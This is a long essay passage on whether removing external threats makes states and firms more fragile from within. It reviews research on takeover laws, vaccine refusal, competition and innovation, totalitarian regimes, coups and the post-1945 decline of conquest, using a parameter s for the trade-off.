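Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, examined whether the need to keep customers is enough to keep managers alert after laws make takeovers harder. They measured an industry's concentration by adding up the squares of its firms' market shares. After the laws passed, the average company's return on assets fell by 0.6 percentage points, from about 7.4%. It fell by 1.5 points in the most concentrated fifth of industries and by only 0.1 in the least concentrated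 fifth.

Wages, overheads and input costs rose only in the concentrated industries. Investors seem to have expected this, since share prices fell by 0.67% in the most concentrated third of industries around the first newspaper reports of each law and barely moved in the least concentrated third.

If these results are right, one kind of rivalry can substitute for another, and serious complacency sets in only when the last kind disappears. A state that makes peace with its neighbour might not become much slacker, because it still competes with other states for trade, skilled migrants and influence, whereas a singleton would have no outside competitors left.

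### Were the laws a fair test?

The takeover studies assume that the laws they examine changed companies' risk of being taken over. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, give several reasons to doubt this. One is that 38 states passed earlier, very strong takeover laws between 1968 and 1981, which stayed in force until a Supreme Court ruling in June 1982. Massachusetts companies had this protection from 1976 to 1982, so a study that starts in 1976 and treats every year before the state's 1989 law as unprotected misclassifies six of the years when those companies were safest from takeover.

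Some companies had also lobbied for the laws. Bertrand and Mullainathan mention that executives of the Greyhound bus company practically wrote Arizona's law. Companies that lobbied usually expected a takeover attempt, so their later performance may reflect the problems that had attracted the raider.

In *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, an earlier draft, Karpoff and Wittry repeated the basic tests of eight studies, covering seven outcomes such as return on assets and capital spending. When they accounted for other laws, court decisions and companies' own defences, the business combination laws no longer had a statistically significant effect on four of the outcomes. For five outcomes, the effect came mainly from companies that had lobbied. The laws had no significant effect on any outcome among companies that already had their own defences.

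Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, is more sceptical still. He reports that Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan reran three influential studies in 2016 and traced each result to flaws in the data or design. Baker himself argues that the state laws add little because a board can adopt a "poison pill" when a raider appears, so every company has a "shadow pill". The pill, which Delaware's courts accepted in 1985, makes a takeover ruinously expensive by giving every shareholder except the raider rights to new shares. The usual statistical method can give misleading results when states pass laws in different years, so Baker used newer methods and found little evidence that the laws changed how companies behaved.

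If Baker is right, the laws removed almost no external hazard, so the studies cannot show what happens when a large hazard disappears. Rome's destruction of Carthage is a weak test of *s* for the same reason.

*The Effect of Takeover Protection in Quiet Life and Bonding Firms* (Fich, Harford and Yore, 2024) estimates how much shareholders value an extra dollar of company cash, which is less than a dollar if they expect managers to waste it. Before takeover protection laws, the figure was about 62 cents for the average company, and afterwards it rose by about 24 cents. But in concentrated industries with little competition from imports, it fell by 26 to 30 cents. Fich and colleagues ran the checks that Karpoff and Wittry had recommended, and the results held.

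They argue that the average rise occurs because protection makes promises credible. A large customer will invest more in working with a supplier if no raider can buy the supplier and break their agreement. Security might similarly make lenders and provinces more willing to rely on a government's word. This would lower the internal hazard, and would have to be weighed against any loss of effort.

None of these studies measures whether sheltered companies went on to fail more often. A company whose return on assets falls from 7.4% to 6.8% is a worse investment, but it is not close to bankruptcy. Some evidence from the same laws suggests that sheltered managers made acquisitions that reduced the risk of financial distress at their shareholders' expense. For companies like these, *s* could be below 0 even though they had become less efficient.

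### Smallpox vaccination in Glasgow

Glasgow, where Watt had counted measles deaths a century earlier, provides a test of complacency in ordinary families. Scotland required parents to vaccinate their infants against smallpox from 1863. Smallpox killed 2,197 people in the city in the decade before compulsion took effect, and 122 in the 25 years from 1875 to 1899. Two epidemics then struck between 1900 and 1904, and some districts suffered far more than others. In 1907 a new law let parents refuse vaccination by signing a declaration of conscientious objection.

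*Local infectious disease experience influences vaccine refusal rates* (Angelopoulos, Stewart and Mancy, 2023) compares 25 wards of the city. Smallpox had killed nobody in some wards and more than 0.7 per 1,000 residents in the worst hit. Vaccine refusals averaged about 14% of births between 1907 and 1913 and were more common where the epidemics had been mild. A ward with a smallpox death rate 0.17 per 1,000 higher, a typical difference between wards, had a refusal rate roughly 2.5 percentage points lower in 1907.

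The epidemics had hit poor and crowded districts hardest, and poverty might affect refusal for other reasons, so Angelopoulos and colleagues adjusted for crowding, the size of homes and the share of residents born in Ireland. The link became stronger, but 25 wards in one city could still differ in ways that nobody recorded. The city's medical officer had seen similar behaviour during the epidemics. People sought revaccination in tenements where there had been an outbreak, but he found "complete apathy" elsewhere in the infected districts.

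The link between deaths and refusal weakened each year and was no longer statistically significant by the end of the period, less than ten years after the second epidemic. Some families had moved, and others had presumably stopped thinking about the epidemic. If governments forget this quickly, complacency would have most of its effect within a few decades of an enemy's disappearance, and the internal hazard would then settle at a higher level.

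But fear of one disease did not seem to make parents more careful about another. Parents in wards that had lost more people to measles or scarlet fever in the same years were no more willing to vaccinate against smallpox, although those diseases varied less between wards, which weakens the comparison. On this evidence, a government that loses its foreign enemy would become careless only about foreign enemies, and this would do little harm if it had none left.

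Complacency can raise the internal hazard only if the effort made against the enemy also guarded against danger from within. A solvent treasury helps with both because it pays the army and police in peacetime as well as in war, whereas a border fortress offers little protection against a coup. Fear of a takeover is more like the treasury, since it pushes a company to keep its costs down in general.

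### Learning from rocket launches

Success can also make organisations complacent. *Failing to Learn?* (Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, 2010) compared what organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned from successful and failed launches. The organisations improved more after failures, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. They also learned more from large failures than from small ones.

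Success can make an organisation complacent, probably because it seems to confirm whatever the organisation did, including its mistakes, while a failure forces people to look for a cause. In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and struck one of its booster rockets. The mission ended safely, and NASA kept flying. In January 2003 foam struck the wing of Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

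A government that has never come close to collapse resembles NASA before the Columbia disaster, because its record consists almost entirely of successes. Launch agencies still get regular feedback, since they lose rockets from time to time and carry on. A state rarely survives its own collapse to learn from it, but it can study the collapses of other states. A world authority could learn only from its own near misses and the history of the governments it had replaced.

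### Competition and innovation

An institution without rivals can stop improving without becoming complacent, because it has lost other institutions to learn from. Giroud and Mueller cite a 1996 finding by Stephen Nickell that British manufacturers in more competitive industries had faster productivity growth. They point out that managers in those industries may not have worked harder, since firms with more competitors also have more successes to copy and failures to avoid.

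Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues argued in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, in an upside-down U. Their explanation depends on whether firms in an industry are level with each other or one has pulled ahead.

Suppose a firm with a technological lead earns 10 and a firm that lags earns nothing. Two firms with equal technology each earn 6 if competition is weak, but only 1 if it is fierce, because they undercut each other's prices.

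| Reward for innovating | Weak competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| A level firm pulls ahead | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| A lagging firm catches up | 6 − 0 = 6 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Fierce competition gives evenly matched firms a strong reason to pull ahead to escape it, but it leaves a lagging firm with little to gain from catching up. When competition is weak, lagging firms catch up quickly and then see little reason to pull ahead, so most industries consist of evenly matched firms, and more competition increases innovation. When competition is already fierce, one firm usually leads and the others have stopped trying to catch up, so more competition reduces innovation.

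Aghion and colleagues tested how competition affects innovation in 311 British companies between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and treated smaller profit margins as a sign of more competition. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. This upside-down U remained when they used outside changes in competition, such as privatisations and the opening of the European single market.

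The curve has not held up consistently in later studies. Juan Correa (2012) reanalysed the same data and found a positive relationship between competition and innovation until a break in the early 1980s, and none afterwards. Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. Competition from Chinese imports seems to have increased patenting by European firms and reduced it among American ones. The direction of the effect may well depend on how far firms are behind their strongest competitors, as the theory implies, but these results don't support treating the curve as a general law.

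An institution without rivals is at the far left of the curve, where there is no competition. The British data are little help there, because every industry in them had some competition. A monopolist can also innovate a great deal. AT&T controlled most of the American telephone system when its Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947. The evidence suggests that an institution without rivals would improve more slowly than one with a few, but not that it would stop improving.

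### Hanson on competent government

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, extends the argument from firms to whole societies in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks that until a few centuries ago most societies were fairly well adapted to their circumstances. Governments did little and did it poorly, so competition decided most matters. Competition between societies also drove cultural evolution, so customs that weakened a group tended to disappear.

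Governments have since taken over much more of life, perhaps because they have become more competent. Hanson expects the trend to continue, partly because of his invention, futarchy, in which betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve goals that voters have set. If it works as he hopes, it might lead to larger alliances or even a world government. But a society that manages itself well needs less competition, and with less competition its culture can drift towards harmful customs that nothing corrects. Places that use the new competence to pursue harmful goals would get worse faster.

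Hanson is still optimistic about the long run. He thinks other places would aim their governments at goals that help them last, and that the greater variety would eventually make the world better adapted, after a possibly painful transition. This optimism depends on there being many societies. If each has a 30% chance of choosing goals that keep it healthy, the chance that none of twenty independent societies chooses well is less than 0.1%. A single world authority would have a 70% chance of choosing badly, which would produce the bad singleton that worries Bostrom.

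A commenter on the post disputed the contrast between government and competition, arguing that a market is itself a widely distributed form of government and that the more basic difference is between centralised and distributed power. If so, a world authority would not have to give up selection. Its provinces could run different schools and tax systems, and people could move to the ones that worked best. Hanson accepts that governments often use competition at smaller scales. But provinces strong enough to experiment freely might also be strong enough to break away, so this remedy for stagnation could make faction more dangerous.

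Selection between societies may also have been too slow for its loss to matter soon. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how quickly groups had replaced one another, and concluded that a single beneficial custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Useful customs often spread much faster, so people must mostly have learned them by other means, such as imitation, which requires variety but not conquest.

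### When stagnation is fatal

A company that makes the same product at the same cost for thirty years fails mainly because a competitor has learned to make it more cheaply. Without competitors, it can stagnate and survive. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued along these lines that a totalitarian world government could stagnate without collapsing.

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is a partial example of stagnation without rivals. From the 1630s the shoguns restricted foreign trade and travel, and for two centuries their military technology barely changed. Outdated weapons did the regime little harm while no strong foreign power came near, but they threatened its survival once better-armed rivals appeared. American warships arrived in 1853, and the regime fell fifteen years later. However, farming and commerce developed a good deal under the restrictions, and the shoguns' long-standing financial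 problems also contributed to the regime's fall.

Without rivals, stagnation is fatal only if some other shock requires states to adapt, such as a new disease, a change in climate or a technology that small groups can use to do great harm. The more often such shocks come, the more stagnation adds to the internal hazard. Suppose one comes every 200 years on average and destroys one in ten of the states it hits. Shocks then account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.25% internal hazard in the running example. If stagnation raises the chance of destruction to three in ten, the internal hazard rises by 0.1 percentage points, and *s* is 0.4. If shocks come only every thousand years on average, the same stagnation gives an *s* of 0.08.

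The harm from not adapting can also grow with time, as an institution falls further behind its circumstances. If a shock every 200 years destroys one in ten states at first, and the proportion rises by ten percentage points each century, the extra hazard reaches 0.25 points after five centuries, which brings *s* to 1. A historian who looked only at the first hundred years would find an *s* of at most 0.2.

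Complacency can end an institution without a rival or an unusual shock, because it weakens the defences against dangers that are always present. The 0.25% internal hazard might come from one serious plot every 20 years, with one plot in twenty succeeding. If careless guards let 8% of plots succeed instead of 5%, the hazard rises to 0.4%, and *s* is 0.6. This figure should include only complacency caused by the enemy's disappearance, because a state that has gone fifty years without a coup may relax its guard against coups even with a hostile army on its border.

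## When does removing an enemy also lower the danger from within?

Removing an enemy also lowers the danger from within when the enemy was causing revolts or coups, in which case *s* is below 0. Wars against a rival can drain the treasury and discredit the government. The rival may also arm rebels and shelter exiles, and if it is freer or richer, subjects and officials may conclude from its example that they could live better. The evidence is strongest for war, although it mostly concerns the danger from losing one.

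### Defeat and revolution

The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued in 1979 that pressure from foreign rivals helped cause the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. All three countries were monarchies that depended on peasant farming and had to compete with richer or better organised states. To raise the money and soldiers they needed, their governments had to tax landowners or impose reforms on them, and the landowners were often strong enough to refuse. Once a government could no longer pay its expenses or control its army, peasants who had resented their landlords for generations could attack them with little fear of punishment.

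France helped defeat Britain in America, but it had borrowed so much that the king needed the nobles and clergy to give up tax privileges, and their resistance brought on the crisis of 1789. In China, defeat by Japan in 1895 pushed the dynasty into reforms that gave provincial elites their own assemblies, which those elites used against the dynasty in 1911. Russia is the most useful case because the same regime faced revolt during a war twice. In 1905 it lost a short, distant war to Japan, made peace and used its army to crush the revolts at home. In 1917, after two and a half years of war with Germany, soldiers in the capital joined the revolt and the tsar fell.

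Three revolutions cannot show how often defeat leads to revolution. In 1990 the political scientist Barbara Geddes checked the argument against Latin American history and found that most of the defeated countries had no revolution, while Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a defeat. Skocpol's account also treats rivals as a trigger. If the rivals vanished, the landowners' veto and the peasants' resentment would remain, and a famine or a debt crisis might set off the same collapse a generation later. On her account, *s* is far below 0 only if such other triggers are rare.

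Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller (1992), in *War and the Fate of Regimes*, used a much larger sample, covering every country's participation in an international war between 1816 and 1975. They looked for violent regime changes that came from inside the country, which separates internal failures from cases where a victor installed a new government. Because they assumed that people hold governments responsible for the results of foreign policy, they expected the risk of such a change to depend on whether a country had started the war or been its target, whether it won, and what the war cost. They found all three relationships in the data, and these held up under their checks.

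However, every country in that sample had gone to war, so the results only compare some wars with others. *s* requires comparing a country that has an enemy with the same country after the enemy has gone.

### How war changes the risk of a coup

Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, studied leaders instead of regimes and separated regular departures, such as losing an election, from irregular ones, such as a coup. About 8% of leaders who left in the regular way later suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those removed irregularly. International conflict barely changed the risk of a regular departure but strongly changed the risk of an irregular one.

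Goemans expected victory to lower the risk of a coup and defeat to raise it. Victory raises the army's prestige and gives ambitious officers a legal route to power. It also makes a coup harder to organise, because each plotter doubts that enough others will join. After a defeat, officers face reorganisation, the end of their careers or a peace treaty that shrinks the army, so they have more to gain from seizing power and can justify it more easily.

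Some leaders have gone to war because they already feared a coup. In 1978 Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, sent troops into Tanzania in pursuit of soldiers who had mutinied against him. When Tanzanian forces retook the area, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where there had been no fighting, and concluded that they were executed mutineers left to look like battle casualties. The Tanzanians advanced into Uganda and overthrew Amin the next year. Cases like this complicate any estimate of *s*, because a historian who saw only that coup plots and foreign wars happened at the same time might blame the wars for the plots.

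Goemans's data would also count a general who replaced another general as an irregular removal even if nothing else about the government changed.

To see how large the effect of war could be, suppose the state in the running example fights a war every 20 years on average. One war in twenty ends in conquest, which gives the external hazard of 0.25% a year. Another three in twenty end in a lesser defeat, and one in six of those defeats leads to a revolution. Defeats then account for 0.125 percentage points, or half, of the 0.25% internal hazard. If the enemy disappears and no other wars replace these, the internal hazard halves, *s* is −0.5, and the mean life rises to 800 years, compared with 400 if the internal hazard had not changed. These rates are invented, but none is extreme.

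### Foreign help for rebels

Foreign powers can cause internal failure without fighting a war. In 2001 Daniel Byman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, surveyed 74 insurgencies active since the end of the Cold War and judged that support from other states had played a major role in 44 of them. The survey doesn't show how many of those 44 rebellions would have failed, or never started, without that support. States may also prefer to back rebels who are already doing well.

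If the help does matter, *s* can fall far below 0, since a rival can weaken a government that it has no intention of conquering. Suppose the chance of conquest is only 0.01% a year, but the weapons and safe havens that the rival gives to rebels add 0.1 percentage points to the internal hazard. Removing the rival gives an *s* of −10, but the total hazard falls by only 0.11 points, so in such cases the size of the fall is more informative than *s*. Part of this fall is also relabelling, because a rebellion that a foreign power pays for counts as an internal danger although much of its strength comes from outside. The reverse happens when a kingdom annexes its neighbour and the neighbour's ambitious nobles become an internal danger.

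Foreign governments sometimes go further and replace a regime themselves. According to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, more than 40% of states that undergo foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years. In Hungary in 1919, a Romanian invasion brought down the communist government of Béla Kun, and his successor's forces killed roughly 5,000 people they took for communists or communist supporters. The 40% figure somewhat overstates the effect of intervention, because foreign powers tend to intervene in countries that are already unstable. Still, a state that survives foreign intervention can face a higher internal hazard for years, which a state without rivals would avoid.

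### Caplan on totalitarian regimes

A better-governed neighbour can also win the loyalty of a government's people without doing anything hostile. Bryan Caplan builds on this in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, eds., 2008). He defines totalitarian regimes as those that try to remake human behaviour through an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the economy and the media. The main ones did not last long, and he asks whether that was inherent or accidental.

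Nazi Germany fell to military defeat after twelve years. Caplan thinks Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and that a less aggressive foreign policy would have kept him in power for life. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes softened under their successors. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers. After a harder-line period, Gorbachev's reforms got out of control. Deng Xiaoping abandoned most of Maoism in practice within a few years of Mao's death.

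Caplan thinks Communist systems changed because new leaders no longer wanted to make the sacrifices needed to keep them going. Senior officials were the most likely to see foreign countries for themselves, and they could tell that people there were richer and happier. He does not think bad performance brought the systems down, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

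A regime could protect its future leaders from outside influence by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. Caplan thinks this would work for a few generations. But a closed country cannot borrow ideas, so it falls behind, and eventually its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian state with rivals must therefore choose between exposing its future leaders to outside influence and becoming too weak to defend itself.

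A totalitarian world government would escape this choice. It would have no rival to fall behind, and its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life existed. Caplan adds that a world of a few totalitarian states would be nearly as stable, as in George Orwell's *1984*, where three such powers fight endlessly and "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn". So the regime is threatened from within by a rival that people would prefer to live under. An equally miserable rival might even help the regime by keeping its supporters fervent.

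The argument also applies less to ordinary authoritarian governments. Caplan notes that they can let their people see the outside world with little harm to themselves, because many of them provide reasonable prosperity, and that they have been quite durable. For a world authority of that kind, losing its rivals would remove very little internal danger in this way.

### What his probabilities imply

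Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if it falls to one. With technology that could solve the problem of succession, such as cheap genetic screening for personality, his estimate is 3% if parents alone decide how to use it and 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

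These numbers combine the chance that such a government arises with the chance that it lasts, but they still put an upper limit on the hazard he could have in mind. Suppose the world has one government and at most one totalitarian regime ever arises from it. If the combined chance is 25%, the regime's chance of lasting a thousand years must be at least 25%. With a constant hazard *h*, exp(−1000*h*) is then at least 0.25, so *h* is at most 0.14% a year and the mean life is at least about 720 years.

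Totalitarian regimes with free neighbours have done far worse. If they last 70 years on average, their hazard is about 1.4% a year, ten times as high. Even that average is generous, since Nazi Germany lasted only twelve years. Suppose half of the hazard is the danger of defeat. Removing it would leave an internal hazard of 0.7%, which would have to fall by four-fifths to reach 0.14%. That requires an *s* of about −0.8. Caplan's estimate therefore depends on foreign influence having caused most of the internal danger, and his evidence for that is a handful of successions.

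He offers the figures to make disagreement clearer and does not claim they are precise. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that anyone the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1% over roughly the next century. The two estimates are closer than they seem, since his 5% spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5% per century.

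### Too few cases, and other causes

Caplan acknowledges that the main obstacle is the small number of observations, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc essentially counts as one. All the cases come from the twentieth century, when totalitarian states had much richer rivals.

Successions can soften a regime for purely domestic reasons. The officials around Stalin had lived with the danger that he would have them shot, so they had a strong reason to end the terror whatever they knew about life abroad. Within weeks of his death in 1953 they released more than a million prisoners. Deng, too, had been a victim of Mao's purges. Foreign example probably played some part in China, since Deng visited Japan and Singapore in 1978 just as the reforms began. But Caplan's argument holds only if foreign example was the main cause, and nobody has separated its effect from that of domestic motives.

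Succession can also destroy a regime that has no strong rival. The Qin dynasty conquered the last of the other Chinese kingdoms in 221 BC and ruled by harsh laws and forced labour, with only nomads on its northern frontier to fear. When the first emperor died in 210 BC, two officials forged an order that made his heir kill himself and put a younger son on the throne. Revolts began the next year, and the dynasty was gone by 206 BC. Some of the rebels were restoring the conquered kingdoms, so the danger was partly external, but no free and prosperous neighbour had corrupted the Qin court.

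A reader of Caplan's summary on Econlib (2005) offered Egypt as a counterexample, a state that faced little outside pressure yet lasted for thousands of years. That is much truer of Egypt's customs than of its governments. Ancient Egypt had about thirty dynasties in some three thousand years, roughly one a century, and the country split apart several times.

North Korea does not fit Caplan's account neatly either. Isolation has helped keep its ruling family in power through two successions, as he would predict. But in more than seventy years its neighbours, including a far richer South Korea, have not overwhelmed it, partly because it has nuclear weapons and a powerful ally in China. Poverty may be less of a military handicap to closed regimes than Caplan assumed.

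Free neighbours also give people somewhere to go. Bostrom counted emigration among the escapes that a singleton would close off, and The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by American law professors, adds that people who could neither leave nor vote the government out would have only violent rebellion left. But emigration can also prolong a regime. In 1980 Cuba let about 125,000 people leave for Florida, including many of the government's critics. If a regime's opponents have nowhere to go, they stay in the country, which raises *s*.

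### When a threat binds and when it strains

An enemy can both hold a state together and wear it down, so the sign of *s* depends on which effect is larger. In the common-enemy model, an invader keeps factions from fighting only if it would probably conquer the country while they fought. Beyond that point, a stronger enemy gives them no more reason to keep the peace, but the cost of resisting it keeps rising. Internal hazard may therefore be lowest when the threat is moderate, as in this invented example, where every state has an internal hazard of 0.35% a year once its enemy has gone.

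| Threat | External hazard removed, per year | Internal hazard with the enemy | Internal hazard without it | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05% | 0.35% | 0.35% | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.35% | 0.4 |
| Severe | 0.5% | 0.45% | 0.35% | −0.2 |

Sallust's Rome and Skocpol's Russia could then both be right, because they describe different parts of the range.

The longer a threat lasts, the more likely it probably is to strain a state rather than unite it. The rallies that Myrick found in American opinion faded within weeks, while war debts and casualties accumulate. The Russian monarchy survived a short war in 1905 but not a long one in 1917. Over generations, though, threats can strengthen a state. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers built their tax offices and bureaucracies largely to fight each other, and a state that can collect taxes reliably is also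 better at surviving a bad harvest or a revolt. But the states that built such institutions are the ones that survived to be studied, so their history overstates how much war strengthened states in general.

Both studies of war suggest that the danger from within comes mostly with defeat, so an enemy that a government can hold off with tolerable losses is much more likely to unite the country than one that defeats it every twenty years. An enemy that ordinary people would rather be ruled by is the worst kind, since the prospect of its victory does nothing to unite them.

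No study seems to have measured the level at which a threat stops holding a state together and starts weakening it. Measuring this would require a record of how threatened each state was in each year, including years of peace, and of its internal failures. Until someone assembles that record, the existence of such a turning point is a reasonable guess.

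## Did states fail more from within once conquest became rare?

After conquest became rare, states did not disappear from the map through internal failure more often than before, but governments may have lost control of their countries somewhat more often. New and poor states that joined the count after 1945 could account for much of any increase. The decline of conquest after the Second World War is the closest historical case to removing an external hazard from a whole population of states, but its effects are hard to isolate because the European empires broke up and the Cold War began in the same years.

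### How far the external hazard fell

Fazal (2022) writes in *The Return of Conquest?* that a state disappeared about once every three years between 1816 and 1945, even though the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. Roughly half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

Few states have been conquered since 1945. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq held Kuwait for seven months in 1990 and 1991. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, because both countries lost control of their foreign policy, though their borders did not change.

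One death every three years among about 65 states is a hazard of roughly 0.5% a year. According to study notes on Fazal's 2004 article, 35 of the 50 deaths on its list were violent, and at that proportion the external hazard was about 0.36% a year. There have been four violent deaths since 1945. If there were 150 states on average over those 80 years, that is 12,000 state-years and a hazard of about 0.03% a year. The external hazard therefore fell by about a third of a percentage point, or nine-tenths of its old level. According to the same notes, her statistical model gave a similar drop. After allowing for power, alliances and position between two rivals, the hazard of violent death after 1945 was about 6% of what it had been.

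If *s* had been 1, the internal hazard would have risen by the same third of a point, and about forty more states would have ended from within since 1945 than at the old rate.

Fazal's main explanation for the drop is a norm against taking territory by force. Woodrow Wilson promoted it at the end of the First World War, and governments wrote it into the Covenant of the League of Nations and later the UN Charter. After 1945 the United States was strong enough to enforce it. Newly independent countries made the same commitment when they founded regional bodies such as the Organization of African Unity. She also mentions nuclear weapons, the stand-off between the superpowers, and trade, which let countries buy resources they might once have seized.

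The explanation matters for *s* because a norm protects a state whatever its government does, so the ruler can neglect the army and the tax office without losing any land, unlike a ruler whose state depends on its own army for safety.

### Weak states behind fixed borders

The political scientist Boaz Atzili argues in his 2006 doctoral thesis, *Border fixity*, and his 2012 book, *Good Fences, Bad Neighbors*, that fixed borders keep weak states weak. He builds on Tilly's account of how war made European states. When borders could move, rulers who failed to raise taxes, build an administration and unite the population risked losing the country to a stronger neighbour. Since 1945 weak states have been able to survive without doing these things, and Atzili thinks many rulers have neglected them because building a strong state is expensive.

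A government that stops building its institutions because nobody can take its land becomes more likely to fail from within. Fixed borders can also raise the average rate of internal failure without making any one state more likely to fail, because they keep alive weak states that a neighbour would once have conquered (a frailty effect).

Atzili tested his argument on six states that started out weak. He judged their strength by features such as the government's monopoly on force, its tax revenue, the reach of its schools and courts, and how far people identified with the state.

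| State and period | Borders | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brandenburg-Prussia, 1640–1740 | Open to conquest | A minor German state became far stronger than its size and wealth would suggest |
| Argentina, 1810–1880 | Open, with early signs of a norm | The state became more centralised, but taxation and services in the provinces stayed weak |
| Poland-Lithuania, 1648–1795 | Open to conquest | Nobles blocked reform, and neighbours divided up the country |
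| Lebanon, 1950–2006 | Fixed | Civil war broke out, and Syrian and Israeli troops moved in without annexing land |
| Congo, 1960–2006 | Fixed | The state decayed, neighbours invaded, and the borders did not move |
| Israel, 1920–1967 | In dispute | A strong state emerged |

Israel was founded as most of the world was adopting fixed borders, but it still faced the threat of conquest because its neighbours did not accept its existence. Such a threat does not guarantee reform, as the case of Poland-Lithuania shows.

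Congo is the case that fits best. Fazal, who accepts this part of Atzili's argument, notes that the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend his borders. Fazal adds in a later essay, *Conquests Are Back* (2025), that leaders in this position can move money into internal security and repression while they plunder the treasury. Repression may protect the ruler even as it ruins the country. Mobutu held power for almost 32 years, so his regime would look like a success if judged only by how long it lasted.

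### Objections to Atzili's cases

Four scholars reviewed the book, and Atzili replied, in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 5* (Van Evera, Kacowicz and colleagues 2012, H-Diplo). Hendrik Spruyt thought that Atzili had chosen familiar cases that were bound to confirm a familiar theory. He also asked why foreign pressure had not united the people of Lebanon or Congo, where groups welcomed foreign forces as allies against domestic opponents. Perhaps those countries lacked the initial cohesion that Coser and Stein had named as a condition for an enemy to unite people.

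Atzili answered that only a threat to the borders themselves makes rulers build a state. Syria and Israel sent troops into Lebanon but did not try to annex it. His own Polish case weakens this reply, because Poland's neighbours did want its territory and still found nobles who would accept their help in blocking reforms that would have strengthened the crown.

Cameron Thies pointed to leadership as an explanation. Mobutu stole from the state, while David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, forced rival armed groups to accept a single army. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of leaders from those of borders. Atzili agreed that leadership deserved more study.

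Arie Kacowicz argued that state strength explained more in Atzili's book than the norm of fixed borders did. Atzili replied with a comparison. After the 1994 genocide, Rwandan refugees, some of them armed, fled to both Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) and Tanzania. The Tanzanian army and police kept the camps mostly free of weapons, and Tanzania had no war with Rwanda. In Zaire, fighters used the camps as bases for raids, which led to two invasions and a conflict that killed millions of people. This is good evidence that weakness leads to war. But Tanzania had fixed borders too, so the comparison cannot show that fixed borders cause weakness.

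Thies also objected that if safety from conquest weakens states, the strong countries of western Europe should have been growing weaker too. Atzili guessed that a state past a certain threshold keeps its strength, because its bureaucracy and legitimacy no longer depend on the danger of conquest. If so, *s* is above 0 for fragile states and near 0 for sturdy ones. Belgium fits this guess. Germany conquered it twice in the twentieth century, its Dutch and French speakers have quarrelled for generations, and the country has become much more decentralised since the danger passed, but it has not broken up.

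Spruyt would have preferred to compare only states after 1945, which would have controlled for much of what else changed over four centuries. Atzili had intended to do this, but found that nearly all states since 1945 have had fixed borders, so there were almost no states without them to use for comparison.

In 2014 Douglas Gibler and Steven Miller compared countries whose neighbours still threatened their territory after 1945 with countries that faced no such threat. They found that these threats were associated with greater state capacity, and that more capable states were less likely to have civil wars. This supports Atzili's chain of causes with far more than six cases, and suggests an *s* above 0. But the evidence is observational. A government that can afford an army may be more willing to contest a border, so capacity may cause the threat as well as result from it. A neighbour may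 also arm rebels, in which case the threat raises the risk of civil war.

### Wars that start and wars that last

Civil wars seem to be the simplest test of whether states became more fragile. In 2003 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin counted 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 that had each killed at least 1,000 people, 25 of which were still going on in 1999. They found that ongoing wars had been accumulating since the 1950s, although many people blamed the wars of the 1990s on the end of the Cold War. An average of 2.31 wars broke out each year and 1.85 ended, which over 55 years accounts for the 25 that remained.

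The number of wars in progress depends on how often wars start and how long they last. Similarly, if two people in a town catch a disease each year and it lasts a month, the town will usually have no patients. If it lasts fifteen years, the town will eventually have about thirty, although people are no more likely to catch it. The hazard is the risk that a war starts in a state at peace. Fearon and Laitin judged that this risk stayed more or less constant throughout the period, and the number of unfinished wars grew because they were hard to end.

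If states had gradually weakened as the danger of conquest receded, outbreaks should have become more frequent between the 1950s and the 1990s. They did not, which counts against a slow decay like the one Sallust described in Rome. The data begin around 1945, so they cannot exclude a single jump at that time.

Fixed borders may also lengthen civil wars. In an earlier century a neighbour might have cut a civil war short by annexing the country. Fazal cites the sociologist Ann Hironaka, who argues that outside powers now intervene to prolong civil wars in weak states, as South Africa did in Angola in the 1980s. If a state in civil war has a 2% chance of collapse each year, it has about an 11% chance of collapsing during a six-year war and about a 26% chance during a fifteen-year war. The internal hazard can therefore rise even if civil wars break out no more often, and a study of outbreaks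 alone would not detect the rise.

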